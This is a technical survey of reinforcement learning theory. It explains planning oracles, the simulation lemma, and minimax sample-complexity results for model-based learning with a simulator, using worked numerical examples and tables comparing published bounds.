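# Planning oracles in single-agent reinforcement learning: minimax rates and reward-free exploration

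## Planning oracles and how learning rates are measured

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions in an environment whose rules are unknown at the start. An agent repeatedly takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new situation, aiming to collect as much total reward as it can. Theorists want guarantees on how much data an agent needs before it behaves almost as well as one that knew the rules from the beginning. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, studied this question under several performance criteria and sampling methods. This question is harder than the corresponding one in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples.

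Many of the best results come from algorithms that estimate a model of the environment from data, then use a planner to compute a good way of acting in that model. In proofs, theorists usually treat the planner as a black box, a "planning oracle" that they assume exists rather than build. This assumption is mild for a single agent in a small, finite environment, where the best possible learning rates are known up to logarithmic factors. These include rates for reward-free exploration, in which the agent gathers its data before being told what to optimise. In larger environments, assuming an oracle can leave out most of the difficulty of the problem.

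### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has S states, A actions, a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π picks an action in each state, possibly at random.

In the discounted form, the process never stops, and a reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted total from state s under policy π. It is at most 1/(1−γ), called the effective horizon. If the process instead stopped at each step with probability 1−γ, it would last 1/(1−γ) steps on average, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead.

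Values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of wherever the agent lands:

V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′), summing over s′.

The optimal value V⋆ satisfies the same equation with a maximum over actions:

V⋆(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) }.

The expression in braces is Q⋆(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in their textbook draft *Reinforcement Learning* that a single deterministic policy attains the maximum in every state, so an agent gains nothing by remembering its history or by randomising.

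A two-state example can be solved by hand. In the state High, every action gives a reward of 1 and the agent stays in High. In the state Low, there are two actions. "Rest" gives a reward of 0.4 and leaves the agent in Low. "Climb" gives no reward, moves the agent to High with probability one half, and otherwise leaves it in Low. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Then V(High) = 1 + 0.9 V(High), so V(High) = 10. Resting forever in Low is worth 0.4/0.1 = 4. Climbing until it succeeds is worth V = 0.9 (½ × 10 + ½ V), which gives V = 4.5/0.55 ≈ 8.18. Resting once and then climbing is worth less, 0.4 + 0.9 × 8.18 ≈ 7.76, so climbing is optimal.

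In the finite-horizon form the agent plays episodes of exactly H steps, with no discounting, and a value now depends on the step h as well as the state. The Bellman equation becomes

V⋆_h(s) = max over a of { r_h(s, a) + Σ P_h(s′ | s, a) V⋆_{h+1}(s′) }, with V⋆_{H+1} = 0,

and one solves it backwards from the last step. With H = 3 in the same example, High is worth 3, 2 and 1 at steps one, two and three. In Low at the last step, resting pays 0.4 and climbing pays nothing. At step two, resting gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 against ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7 for climbing. At step one, climbing wins by 1.4 to 1.2. So the best policy climbs first and then gives up, even though the rules never change. Near a deadline an investment no longer has time to pay off, and finite-horizon policies therefore have to depend on the step.

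### The planning oracle, and value iteration as one

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, give a clean definition. The oracle takes a fully specified MDP M and returns a policy π with

V⋆_M(s) − V^π_M(s) ≤ ε_opt for every state s,

together with the same bound for Q. (The bound for Q follows from the one for V, since the two Q-functions differ only by the discounted average of the later gap.) The number ε_opt measures the planner's error inside the model it receives. It has no bearing on whether that model resembles the real environment.

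Planning oracles go by several names. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang write "optimization oracle" and "black-box planner", while *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi, 2026) uses "policy-optimization oracle" and "planning oracle". Another name is "plug-in solver". Hu and colleagues also define the oracle more broadly, as one that maximises an objective J, which depends on the policy and the model and need not be expected reward alone. A planner for ordinary rewards may not be able to maximise J, so it is worth checking what each theorem requires its oracle to maximise.

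Value iteration can solve a small finite MDP, so there is no need to assume a planning oracle. It starts with V = 0 everywhere, and each sweep replaces every V(s) with the right-hand side of the optimal Bellman equation, computed with the old values. In the two-state example, this gives the following.

| Sweep | Value of High | Value of Low | Better action in Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | rest |
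| 2 | 1.90 | 0.76 | rest |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.20 | climb |
| 10 | 6.51 | 4.70 | climb |
| 88 | 9.999 | 8.181 | climb |

The method converges because each sweep is a contraction. If two candidate value functions differ by at most d in every state, they differ by at most γd after a sweep, because averaging over next states and maximizing over actions cannot enlarge the difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ. V⋆ is the only function that a sweep leaves unchanged, so each sweep multiplies the distance to V⋆ by at most γ. If all values start at zero, the initial distance is at most 1/(1−γ), and the error after k sweeps is at most γ^k/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, this bound first drops below 0.001 at sweep 88, where it is about 0.00094. The error in High equals the bound, 10 × 0.9^k.

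The oracle has to return a policy, though, and the natural choice is the greedy one, which picks in each state the action that looks best according to the computed values. Its loss can exceed the error in those values. Suppose V̂ is within e of V⋆ everywhere, and let L be the greedy policy's largest loss. At any state, misjudging the optimal action's future costs at most γe and misjudging the greedy action's future costs another γe. The greedy policy then continues from the next state with a loss of at most L, discounted by γ. Hence L ≤ 2γe + γL, or

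L ≤ 2γe/(1−γ).

*Upper bounds on policy loss*, a set of lecture notes, gives the bound with this constant. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) derives a bound of this kind, slightly tighter than an earlier one by Bertsekas. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 18, so a value error of 0.001 guarantees only a policy within 0.018 of optimal. Guaranteeing ε_opt = 0.001 takes 115 sweeps, or 123 by the simpler formula log(2/((1−γ)²ε))/(1−γ) in the textbook by Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues. These guarantees are very pessimistic in the example, where the greedy action in Low is right from the third sweep on, when the values are still off by about 7.

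Each sweep takes roughly S²A multiplications. With a thousand states and ten actions, 115 sweeps take about a billion, which a modern computer handles easily. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy exactly and making it greedy, converges at least as fast per round but must solve a system of S linear equations each round. Linear programming finds an exact optimum in polynomial time even when γ is very close to 1, where value iteration slows down. In the finite-horizon form, H backward steps suffice, and ε_opt is zero apart from rounding error.

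### Sources of data, and what counts as learning fast

Once the transition probabilities are unknown, much depends on how the learner gets to see them. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, organise the field around three arrangements:

- With a simulator, also called a generative model, the learner names any state and action and receives a random next state. No exploration is needed.
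- Online, the learner plays episodes from a starting state and sees only what its own actions lead to. To learn about a remote state it first has to get there.
- Offline, the learner receives a fixed dataset that somebody else's policy produced, and can collect nothing more.

Sample complexity is the amount of data that suffices for an algorithm to return, with probability at least 1−δ, a policy whose value is within ε of optimal. Such a guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Sample complexity is measured in single transitions in simulator results, and usually in episodes of H transitions each in online results.

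Regret is the other common measure, and it applies online. It adds up what the learner gives away while learning:

Regret(K) = Σ { V⋆_1(s_1) − V^{π_k}_1(s_1) }, summing over episodes k = 1, …, K,

where π_k is the policy played in episode k and s_1 the starting state. An algorithm that spends its first million episodes exploring and then outputs an excellent policy may have a fine sample complexity and a terrible regret.

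A regret bound converts directly into a sample complexity bound. If regret grows like C√K, then a policy picked at random from the K that the learner played falls short by C/√K on average, which is below ε once K exceeds C²/ε². Converting in the other direction gives a worse rate. A learner that explores first and then commits to a policy has regret that grows like K^(2/3), even if it switches at the best moment. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes a stronger requirement, called "uniform-PAC", that avoids this loss. A uniform-PAC algorithm limits the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε for all values of ε simultaneously, which implies a regret bound.

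The minimax rate is the sample complexity, or the regret, of the best possible algorithm on the hardest MDP of a given size. Establishing it takes two proofs. To prove the upper bound, theorists give an algorithm and show that it succeeds on every MDP. To prove the lower bound, they usually follow a strategy described by Chen and colleagues and construct a family of MDPs that require different policies but are so similar that no statistical test can tell them apart from the available data. When the two bounds agree up to constants and logarithmic factors, theorists regard the rate as settled. The bounds often agree only for a limited range of ε, because an algorithm may need a large initial amount of data, called the burn-in, before it reaches the minimax rate. Chen and colleagues point out that much of the earlier literature had sharp guarantees only after an enormous burn-in.

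Minimax is a worst-case notion. It gives no credit for an easy environment, and the two-state example above is a very easy one.

### Conventions on reward and time

Unless stated otherwise, rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so the value of an episode can be as large as H. Transitions in episodes are time-inhomogeneous, meaning the transition table P_h can differ at each step h. According to Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, theorists like this setting because optimal rates are often simpler to prove, but practitioners rarely use it because policies and value functions take H times as much memory. Learning also takes more data, because there are H transition tables to estimate instead of one.

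Under these conventions, the minimax rate for online learning is SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, as Steier reports. That is SAH⁴/ε² transitions. With a simulator and discounting, the rate is SA/((1−γ)³ε²) transitions. If H is substituted for 1/(1−γ), the online rate is larger by a factor of H because of the separate tables.

Some papers cap the total reward of an episode at 1 instead, so their bounds have smaller powers of H. Hu and colleagues do this, and note that dividing per-step rewards by H enforces the cap. An error of ε after this division corresponds to an error of Hε before it, so substituting Hε for ε turns H³/ε² into H/ε².

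| | Each step's reward at most 1 | Episode's total reward at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value | H | 1 |
| Episodes for an ε-optimal policy | SAH³/ε² | SAH/ε² |
| Matching regret after K episodes | √(SAH³K) | √(SAHK) |

For H = 100, the two expressions in the middle row differ by a factor of ten thousand, even though they describe the same performance on a rescaled problem. Comparing papers without checking their reward conventions can therefore suggest progress where there is none. However, a bound proved under the cap on total reward covers more cases than a rescaled per-step bound, because dividing by H only produces problems in which no single step's reward exceeds 1/H, while the cap also allows the whole reward to arrive in one step.

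### From an accurate model to a good policy

Suppose the learner has estimated a model M̂ and passed it to the planning oracle, which returned π̂. How good is π̂ in the real environment M? Write V for values in M and V̂ for values in M̂, and let Δ be the largest gap between V^π(s) and V̂^π(s) over all policies π and all states. Then split the loss of π̂ into three differences:

V⋆ − V^π̂ = (V^π⋆ − V̂^π⋆) + (V̂^π⋆ − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂).

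The first and last differences each compare one policy across the two models, so each is at most Δ. The middle difference compares two policies in M̂, where the oracle guarantees that no policy beats π̂ by more than ε_opt. The total is therefore at most 2Δ + ε_opt. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives this derivation for an exact planner, where ε_opt = 0.

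Nearly every use of a planning oracle rests on some version of this decomposition. Theorems of this type hold for any planner because they don't depend on its internals. The optimal policy π⋆ is fixed before any data arrive, so ordinary statistics can control its term. The term for π̂ is harder to control because π̂ depends on the same random data as M̂, and a planner tends to pick policies whose values M̂ overestimates. Taking the worst case over all policies is a safe way to handle this, but it requires more samples.

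It remains to bound Δ, and for this there is the simulation lemma, which goes back to work on exploration by Kearns and Singh (2002). Let ε_T be the largest error in any next-state distribution, measured by adding up the absolute errors over all next states. If the rewards are known, then for every policy and every state

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ γ ε_T / (2(1−γ)²).

A reward error of up to ε_R adds ε_R/(1−γ). The finite-horizon version, with known rewards, is ε_T H(H−1)/4.

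The proof subtracts one Bellman equation from the other, which cancels the rewards and leaves two terms. The first, γ(P − P̂)V^π, is the effect of a single wrong transition. Both distributions sum to 1, so shifting V^π by a constant doesn't change this term. Centring V^π so that its entries lie within 1/(2(1−γ)) of zero therefore bounds the term by γε_T/(2(1−γ)). The second, γP̂(V^π − V̂^π), is the discounted gap from the next state onward, which is at most γ times the largest gap. Solving for the largest gap gives the lemma. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the size of the values, and the other from errors accumulating over time.

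The lemma can be very loose. At γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.1 it allows an error of 495, although no value exceeds 100. Lobel and Parr trace this to the recursion, which lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all there is. By tracking how much the two state distributions still overlap after t steps, they obtain the exact worst case,

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

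which is about 83 for the same numbers. An example with two states attains it: in the true model a state paying 1 keeps the agent forever, and in the wrong model the agent leaks out with probability ε_T/2 per step into a state that pays nothing. Transition error thus acts like extra discounting. For small ε_T the classical bound and the exact one agree to first order, so the improvement matters little for learning rates as ε shrinks.

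Other versions change what the error term measures. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, split the value difference into transition and reward errors at each step. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version that replaces the largest transition error with an average over the states and actions the policy visits. This averaged form matters for online learning because an agent doesn't need to know much about a state it can rarely reach.

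With N samples per state and action, the error in an estimated distribution over S outcomes is about √(S/N). Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues put this into the simulation lemma and get a total requirement of about S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples. This exceeds the minimax rate with a simulator by a factor of S/(1−γ), because the argument requires an accurate model, which has about S²A unknown numbers, when the goal is only a good policy.

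In the two-state example, suppose the learner estimates the chance of a successful climb as 0.4 when the true value is 0.5. Then ε_T = 0.2, and the simulation lemma allows a value error of up to 9. The actual error in Low is 0.36 (7.83 against 8.18), and the planner still returns an optimal policy. It would choose resting only if the estimate fell below 0.074. After twenty trial climbs, the estimate would be that low only if at most one had succeeded, which has a probability of about 1 in 50,000. Estimating the probability of success itself to within 0.01, at one standard error, would take 2,500 trials.

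### Why theorists assume the planner

The main reason to assume a planning oracle is to separate the computation a problem requires from the data it requires. According to the lecture notes *Approximate Planning*, the question with a known model is how many iterations of computation it takes to find a near-optimal policy, and with an unknown model it is mainly how many data points. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang introduce their oracle explicitly to decouple the two. A sample-complexity theorem proved this way stays valid when someone invents a faster planner, and a poor planner cannot explain a failure to learn, because ε_opt accounts for planning error separately.

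Chen and colleagues list reuse among the advantages of learning a model. The same estimate can serve a new task without new data, because only the reward given to the planner changes. Reward-free exploration depends entirely on this reuse.

An oracle result does not bound running time. This matters little for finite MDPs of moderate size, where value iteration can do the planning. It matters more when S is extremely large, or when the agent cannot observe the state and planning is intractable even with a perfect model. Running time also depends on how often the algorithm calls the planner. Hu and colleagues observe that most existing algorithms for minimising regret call it a number of times proportional to the number of episodes, so even a planner that runs in a minute adds a great deal of running time over a million episodes.

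## Learning from a simulator and planning in the estimated model

An obvious way to learn from a simulator is to draw N next states at every state and action, for SAN samples in total, and plan in the model estimated from them. The estimated probability P̂(s′ | s, a) is the fraction of the N draws at (s, a) that landed in s′, and the estimated model M̂ uses P̂ in place of P. This plug-in method is also called certainty equivalence because the planner treats the estimate as certain. Theorists usually take the rewards as known, since estimating them adds only a lower-order term.

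Theorists took from 1999 to 2020 to prove that this method is essentially the best possible, and they were still removing surplus logarithmic factors in November 2026. As a large example, suppose there are a million states and ten actions, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, so that values reach at most 10 and a shortfall of 1 is acceptable. The transition table then has S²A = 10¹³ entries. Sample counts below omit constants and logarithms unless noted.

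### Why the naive bound has an extra factor of S

The naive argument applies the simulation lemma to an accurate estimated model. In the lecture slides *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, Jamieson first draws enough samples that the total absolute error of every estimated row P̂(· | s, a) is at most (1−γ)²ε. The planner's policy is then at most 2ε worse than optimal.

The factor of S comes from requiring each row to be accurate. A row's total absolute error equals the largest signed sum of its errors over all 2^S ways of assigning a plus or minus to each next state. For one fixed pattern of signs, that sum is the gap between an average of N independent draws and its mean. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, keeps this gap below roughly √(log(1/δ)/N) with probability 1−δ. To cover every pattern at once, the proof divides δ among all 2^S patterns,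 which adds log(2^S), or about 0.7S, to the logarithm in the bound. N must therefore grow in proportion to S to keep the error fixed. The total is S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, or 10¹⁷ in the example.

Planning uses each row only to average a value function over it. If that function is V⋆, which does not depend on the data, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, with one event for each state-action pair instead of 2^S. Jamieson shows that SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples then suffice to estimate Q⋆ to within ε. The greedy policy's error can be larger than the estimate's by a factor of about 1/(1−γ), and compensating for that raises the total to SA/((1−γ)⁶ε²). In the example this is 10¹³ samples, far fewer than 10¹⁷ but still as many as the table has entries.

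### From seven powers of the horizon to three

Kearns and Singh (1999) proposed the simulator as a setting for theory and already had a sample bound linear in S. Their phased Q-learning keeps a table of SA action values and updates it with new batches of samples, without storing a model. It needed SA/((1−γ)⁷ε²) samples, and Li, Wei and colleagues (2020) point out in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the result holds only for a restricted family of MDPs.

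Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, found the right exponent of the horizon, 1/(1−γ), for estimating values. They ran value iteration in the estimated model and proved that SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples give Q⋆ to within ε. For policies, their 2013 journal article reached the same rate only when ε is at most 1/√((1−γ)S). In the example, that is about 0.003, which takes 10⁸ samples per state-action pair, a hundred times the number of entries in each row of the transition matrix. With that much data the estimated model itself is accurate, so the theorem was of little use for understanding learning from scarce data. For ε up to 1, their sample bound for policies grew as the fifth power of the horizon.

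Sidford and colleagues (2018) were the first to get policies at the cubic rate for any ε up to 1. Their variance-reduced Q-value iteration uses a large batch of samples to evaluate one reference value function, then small batches to estimate how the averages change as the values improve. Small batches are enough because the changes are small. But this method ties the sampling to the planning, and the result left open whether the plug-in method was worse or just harder to analyse.

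### The plug-in theorem

It was harder to analyse. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang proved the following. Let γ ≥ 1/2 and 0 < ε ≤ 1/√(1−γ), and for every state and action draw

N ≥ c γ log(c SA/((1−γ)δ)) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples, where c is an absolute constant. Let π̂ be any policy whose Q-function in M̂ is within ε_opt of the best in M̂. Then with probability at least 1−δ, in every state of the real environment,

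V^π̂ ≥ V⋆ − ε − 9ε_opt/(1−γ),

and the same bound holds for Q. Up to logarithms, the total is SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples. Any planner will do.

In the example, N is 1,000 and the total number of samples is 10¹⁰, a thousandth of the number of entries in the table. The estimated model can be very inaccurate at this sample size. Suppose that some action leads to each of the million states with equal probability. A thousand draws reach about a thousand of those states, so P̂ gives probability zero to 99.9% of the possible next states. The total absolute error of the row is 1.998, when the largest possible error is 2. The simulation lemma then bounds the value error only by about 90, although values cannot exceed 10. The average of V⋆ over next states is still estimated well. V⋆ lies between 0 and 10, so its standard deviation over next states is at most 5, and the average of 1,000 draws has a standard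 error of at most 0.16.

### Removing the dependence between the data and the policy

The proof starts from an exact identity. For any policy π,

Q^π − Q̂^π = γ (I − γP^π)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V̂^π,

where P^π is the matrix of transitions between state-action pairs under π. In words, let the agent follow π in the real environment, note at each step how far the estimated row misjudges the average of V̂^π, and add up these misjudgements with discounting. So the task comes down to bounding (P − P̂)V̂^π one row at a time. The proof needs this for the true optimal policy π⋆ and for the planner's policy π̂.

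For an exact planner, V̂^π̂ is the optimal value function of M̂, written V̂⋆. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to V̂⋆, because it requires a function fixed before seeing the data, and V̂⋆ depends on the same draws used to estimate P̂(· | s, a). A union bound over all A^S deterministic policies would avoid this problem, but it brings back the factor of S because log(A^S) = S log A.

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang solve this problem by building, for a state s and a number u, a copy of M̂ in which s is absorbing. An agent that reaches s stays there forever and collects (1−γ)u per step, so s is worth exactly u. The copy doesn't use the draws at s, so its optimal value function is independent of the row P̂(· | s, a), and the usual inequalities apply to that function.

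If u equals V̂⋆(s), the copy and the original have the same optimal values everywhere, because the other states satisfy the same Bellman equations in both. That choice of u depends on the data, but changing u by some amount changes no value by more than that amount, so a nearby u is good enough. A cruder bound places V̂⋆(s) in a short interval around V⋆(s), and the proof lays a grid of 1/(1−γ)² points across it, so one of them is close to V̂⋆(s). The inequality holds at all of these points simultaneously.

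All the dependence now passes through a single number. The grid in the example has 100 points, so it contributes log 100 ≈ 4.6, compared with about 693,000 from the sign patterns in the naive argument.

### The variance argument

This removes the factor of S, but with Hoeffding's inequality the sample size would still depend on the fourth power of the horizon. The inequality bounds the error at each step using the full range of values, 1/(1−γ). These errors accumulate over about 1/(1−γ) steps, so the value error is of order 1/((1−γ)²√N), and N has to grow like 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) for an error of ε.

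Bernstein's inequality charges mainly for the standard deviation instead. Let σ(s) be the standard deviation of the next state's value when the agent follows some policy from s. At any one step σ can be as large as half the full range, but it cannot be that large at every step. Azar and colleagues showed this with a second Bellman equation. Let W(s) be the variance of the discounted total reward from s. Then

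W(s) = γ²σ(s)² + γ² Σ P(s′ | s) W(s′), summing over s′,

so the variance of the future is the part that the next transition resolves plus the part that remains afterwards. Unrolled, the equation makes W the sum of the discounted one-step variances along the way. The total reward lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so W is at most 1/(1−γ)². Spread over 1/(1−γ) steps, this allows a typical σ² of about 1/(1−γ). The standard deviations then sum to about (1−γ)^(−3/2) over the horizon, where Hoeffding's inequality gave (1−γ)^(−2).

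Agarwal, Kakade and Yang bound the expected discounted sum of the standard deviations of the next state's value by √(2/(1−γ)³). With γ = 0.99, this is about 1,414, whereas bounding each step separately gives 10,000. The bound is smaller because the next state's value can vary by the largest possible amount at one transition, but not at each of the next hundred. The required sample size grows with the square of the bound, so the tighter bound reduces it by a factor of the horizon, 1/(1−γ), up to a constant.

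### How accurate and how fast the planner must be

A planner that stops early returns a policy whose value in M̂ differs from V̂⋆ by up to ε_opt. This adds at most 2ε_opt to the error at each step, which accumulates over the effective horizon to give a term of 2γε_opt/(1−γ). Later steps of the proof increase the constant to 9. When the model is accurate for every policy at once, ε_opt enters the loss only once, without this amplification. The plug-in theorem therefore needs far less data but a more accurate planner.

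In the example, the planner's term is 90ε_opt. With ε_opt = 0.01 it is 0.9, almost as large as ε itself. With ε_opt = 0.001 it falls to 0.09, and value iteration is guaranteed to reach that accuracy after 115 sweeps. Each row of P̂ has at most N nonzero entries, so having few samples also reduces the computation needed for planning. A sweep takes at most SAN = 10¹⁰ multiplications, compared with 10¹³ for the true table if it were known and had no zeros. The 115 sweeps take about 10¹² multiplications, or two minutes at ten billion a second.

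In general, value iteration takes time SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) up to logarithms, which is longer than drawing the samples by a factor of the horizon. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang note that a randomised planner from a second 2018 paper by Sidford and colleagues reduces the running time to nearly linear in the number of samples.

### Why no method needs fewer samples

The lower bound comes from problems in which the risk is spread evenly over time. In one state, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step, and each action keeps it there with probability p and otherwise moves it permanently to a state with zero reward. The first state has value 1/(1−γp). When p = γ, the agent survives for about one effective horizon, and the value is roughly 1/(2(1−γ)). Raising one action's survival probability slightly, to p + α, raises the value by about α/(4(1−γ)²), so an advantage of ε needs α ≈ 4(1−γ)²ε.

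To find the better action, the learner has to tell a coin with bias p from one with bias p + α, which takes about p(1−p)/α² flips. Since p(1−p) is about 1−γ, this is about 1/(16(1−γ)³ε²) flips. Any action in any state might be the better one, so the learner must take that many samples from nearly every state-action pair, which gives the factor SA. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the coins have biases of 0.900 and 0.934, and telling them apart takes on the order of 80 flips. Li and colleagues used a two-state problem of this kind in their simulations.

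Azar and colleagues announced a lower bound of SA log(SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) for estimating Q⋆, and later papers relied on it. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in the 2013 version of its proof. They prove a bound of the same form for finding a policy, which applies to learners that fix the number of samples per state-action pair in advance, as the plug-in method does. For learners that choose each query based on earlier answers, Feng and colleagues had proved the bound in 2020 with log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ), so at most a logarithmic factor is in doubt.

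### The minimum sample size and its removal

The condition ε ≤ 1/√(1−γ) in the plug-in theorem implies a minimum sample size. At the largest permitted ε, the formula gives N = 1/(1−γ)², or SA/(1−γ)² samples in total. With γ = 0.99, values go up to 100, but the theorem only covers shortfalls up to 10, which requires at least 10,000 samples per pair. With 1,000 samples per pair, the theorem gives no guarantee, although the same formula would give a shortfall of about 32.

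Li and colleagues trace the barrier to the end of the proof. Bernstein's inequality there involves the variance of V̂⋆, while the Bellman equation for variances concerns the true values of a policy. Exchanging one for the other adds back a multiple of the error being bounded. The multiple is about 1/((1−γ)√N), and the resulting inequality is useful only if the multiple is below 1.

For a fixed policy, they repeat the argument. The leftover term has the same form as the original value error, with the standard deviation σ in place of the reward, so the same bound applies and leaves a smaller remainder. Each round multiplies the remainder by roughly 1/√((1−γ)N), which is below 1 once N exceeds 1/(1−γ), and about log(1/(1−γ)) rounds suffice.

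The planner's policy needs something more. Li and colleagues want a copy of M̂, with one row frozen and u taken from a grid, that has exactly the same optimal policy as M̂. If two actions nearly tie, the small difference between u and its ideal value can flip the choice. They propose two ways around this, neither of which needs new data:

- Perturbed planning adds a tiny random amount to every reward before planning, uniform between 0 and ξ, with ξ proportional to (1−γ)ε/(S⁵A⁵). With probability 1−δ, the best action in every state then leads by at least ξδ(1−γ)/(3SA²).
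- Conservative planning draws one small random tolerance and picks, in each state, the lowest-numbered action whose estimated value is within that tolerance of the best.

Both achieve a sample complexity of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) for every ε up to 1/(1−γ). This lowers the minimum sample size from SA/(1−γ)² to SA/(1−γ), below which no method can do better than a random guess.

The perturbed version needs a stronger oracle, because the planner has to find the exact optimum of the perturbed model. In theory, value iteration does this in about 1/(1−γ) sweeps times a logarithm, but double-precision arithmetic can be too coarse. In the example, ξ is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷, while double precision resolves values near 10 only to about 10⁻¹⁵. Li and colleagues allow the power 5 to be as low as 1, which raises ξ to 3 × 10⁻⁹, but the guaranteed lead at δ = 0.01 is still only 10⁻²⁰. The actual gaps between actions may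 well be much wider than the guarantee.

The perturbation turned out to be a convenience of the proof. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, obtained the optimal rate for the full range of ε without it, at the price of extra logarithms. Their 2026 paper removes those as well. With probability 1−δ, every policy within 1/((1−γ)N) of optimal in M̂ loses at most

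37 √(log(16SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³N))

in the real environment. The new idea concerns the grid of values u. Freeze state s at u, and compare u with what the true transition probabilities at s would give back after one step. The discrepancy increases strictly with u, because the other values never move faster than u does. Bounding it at two endpoints therefore bounds it everywhere between them, and the grid, with the logarithm of its size, becomes unnecessary.

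| Result for policies | Powers of 1/(1−γ) | Largest ε covered | Smallest N per pair | Smallest N in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Singh, 1999 | 7 | 1/(1−γ) | 1/(1−γ)⁵ | 100,000 |
| Azar and colleagues, 2013 version | 3 | 1/√((1−γ)S) | S/(1−γ)² | 100,000,000 |
| Sidford and colleagues, 2018 | 3 | 1 | 1/(1−γ)³ | 1,000 |
| Agarwal, Kakade and Yang | 3 | 1/√(1−γ) | 1/(1−γ)² | 100 |
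| Li and colleagues, modified planning | 3 | 1/(1−γ) | 1/(1−γ) | 10 |
| Zurek and Chen, 2026, plain plug-in | 3 | 1/(1−γ) | 1/(1−γ) | 10 |

Average-reward problems depend on guarantees for very loose targets. In these problems, the agent maximizes its long-run reward per step, and a common approach is to solve a discounted problem with an effective horizon of about h/ε, where the span h measures how much more a good starting state is worth than a bad one. If the discounted problem required at least N = 1/(1−γ)² samples per pair, this approach would need h²/ε². Zurek and Chen prove that h/ε² is enough when the learner knows h, and that this is optimal up to a constant.

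### Finite horizons

With a fixed horizon H, the dependence problem does not arise. The planner works backwards from step H, so its values for step h+1 depend only on the data for steps h+1 onward. These values are independent of the estimated transition table P̂_h, which comes from separate draws, so the proof needs no absorbing states or perturbation.

Li and colleagues prove that plain planning in the estimated model finds an ε-optimal policy with H³/ε² samples for every state, action and step, for any ε up to H. There are SAH such triples, so the total is SAH⁴/ε². The guarantee requires at least about H samples per triple, where earlier work needed H².

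Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, reach a different bound by a much more elementary route. They take one sampled next state for every triple and call the collection a "world". Nothing in a world is random, so each policy earns a definite total there, and its average over worlds is the policy's true value. The value of a policy in M̂ is the average over all the worlds one can assemble from the data. Each total lies between 0 and H, so a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent variables gives N ≈ H² log(1/δ)/ε² for one policy. There are A^(SH) deterministic policies, and covering all of them adds SH log A to the logarithm. Multiplied by the number of triples, this gives

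SAH³ log(1/δ)/ε² + S²AH⁴ log(A)/ε².

The first term has one fewer factor of H than Li and colleagues' bound, and Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. Jamieson's slides give H³ for the total, but that fits only the first term. The second term includes the factor of S again, so the new bound is smaller than Li and colleagues' only when δ is extremely small. With 100 states, 10 actions and H = 10, δ would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁰⁷, ignoring constants. The proof is perhaps more useful than the bound. It doesn't use the variance argument, and it assumes only that the total reward is bounded, whereas other proofs assume a bound on the reward at each step.

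### What is settled, and how model-free methods compare

In their autumn 2026 monograph, Chen and colleagues treat the simulator problem for finite MDPs as solved up to logarithmic factors. Model-based methods reach the optimal rate even when data are scarcest, and they report the same for online and offline learning. Zurek and Chen close the remaining logarithmic gap for discounted problems with non-adaptive sampling.

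Zurek and Chen did not try to optimise their constants, and their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of nearly 10⁸. In the example, with δ = 0.01, their theorem requires 32 million samples per pair, whereas the rate without constants gives 1,000. The total is then 3 × 10¹⁴ samples, about thirty times the number of entries in the model. The theorem guarantees a good policy from fewer samples than the model has entries only when there are more than roughly 40 million states. Even so, the theorem improves on the naive argument in the example, where the naive argument with its own constants would need about 1,700 times as many samples.

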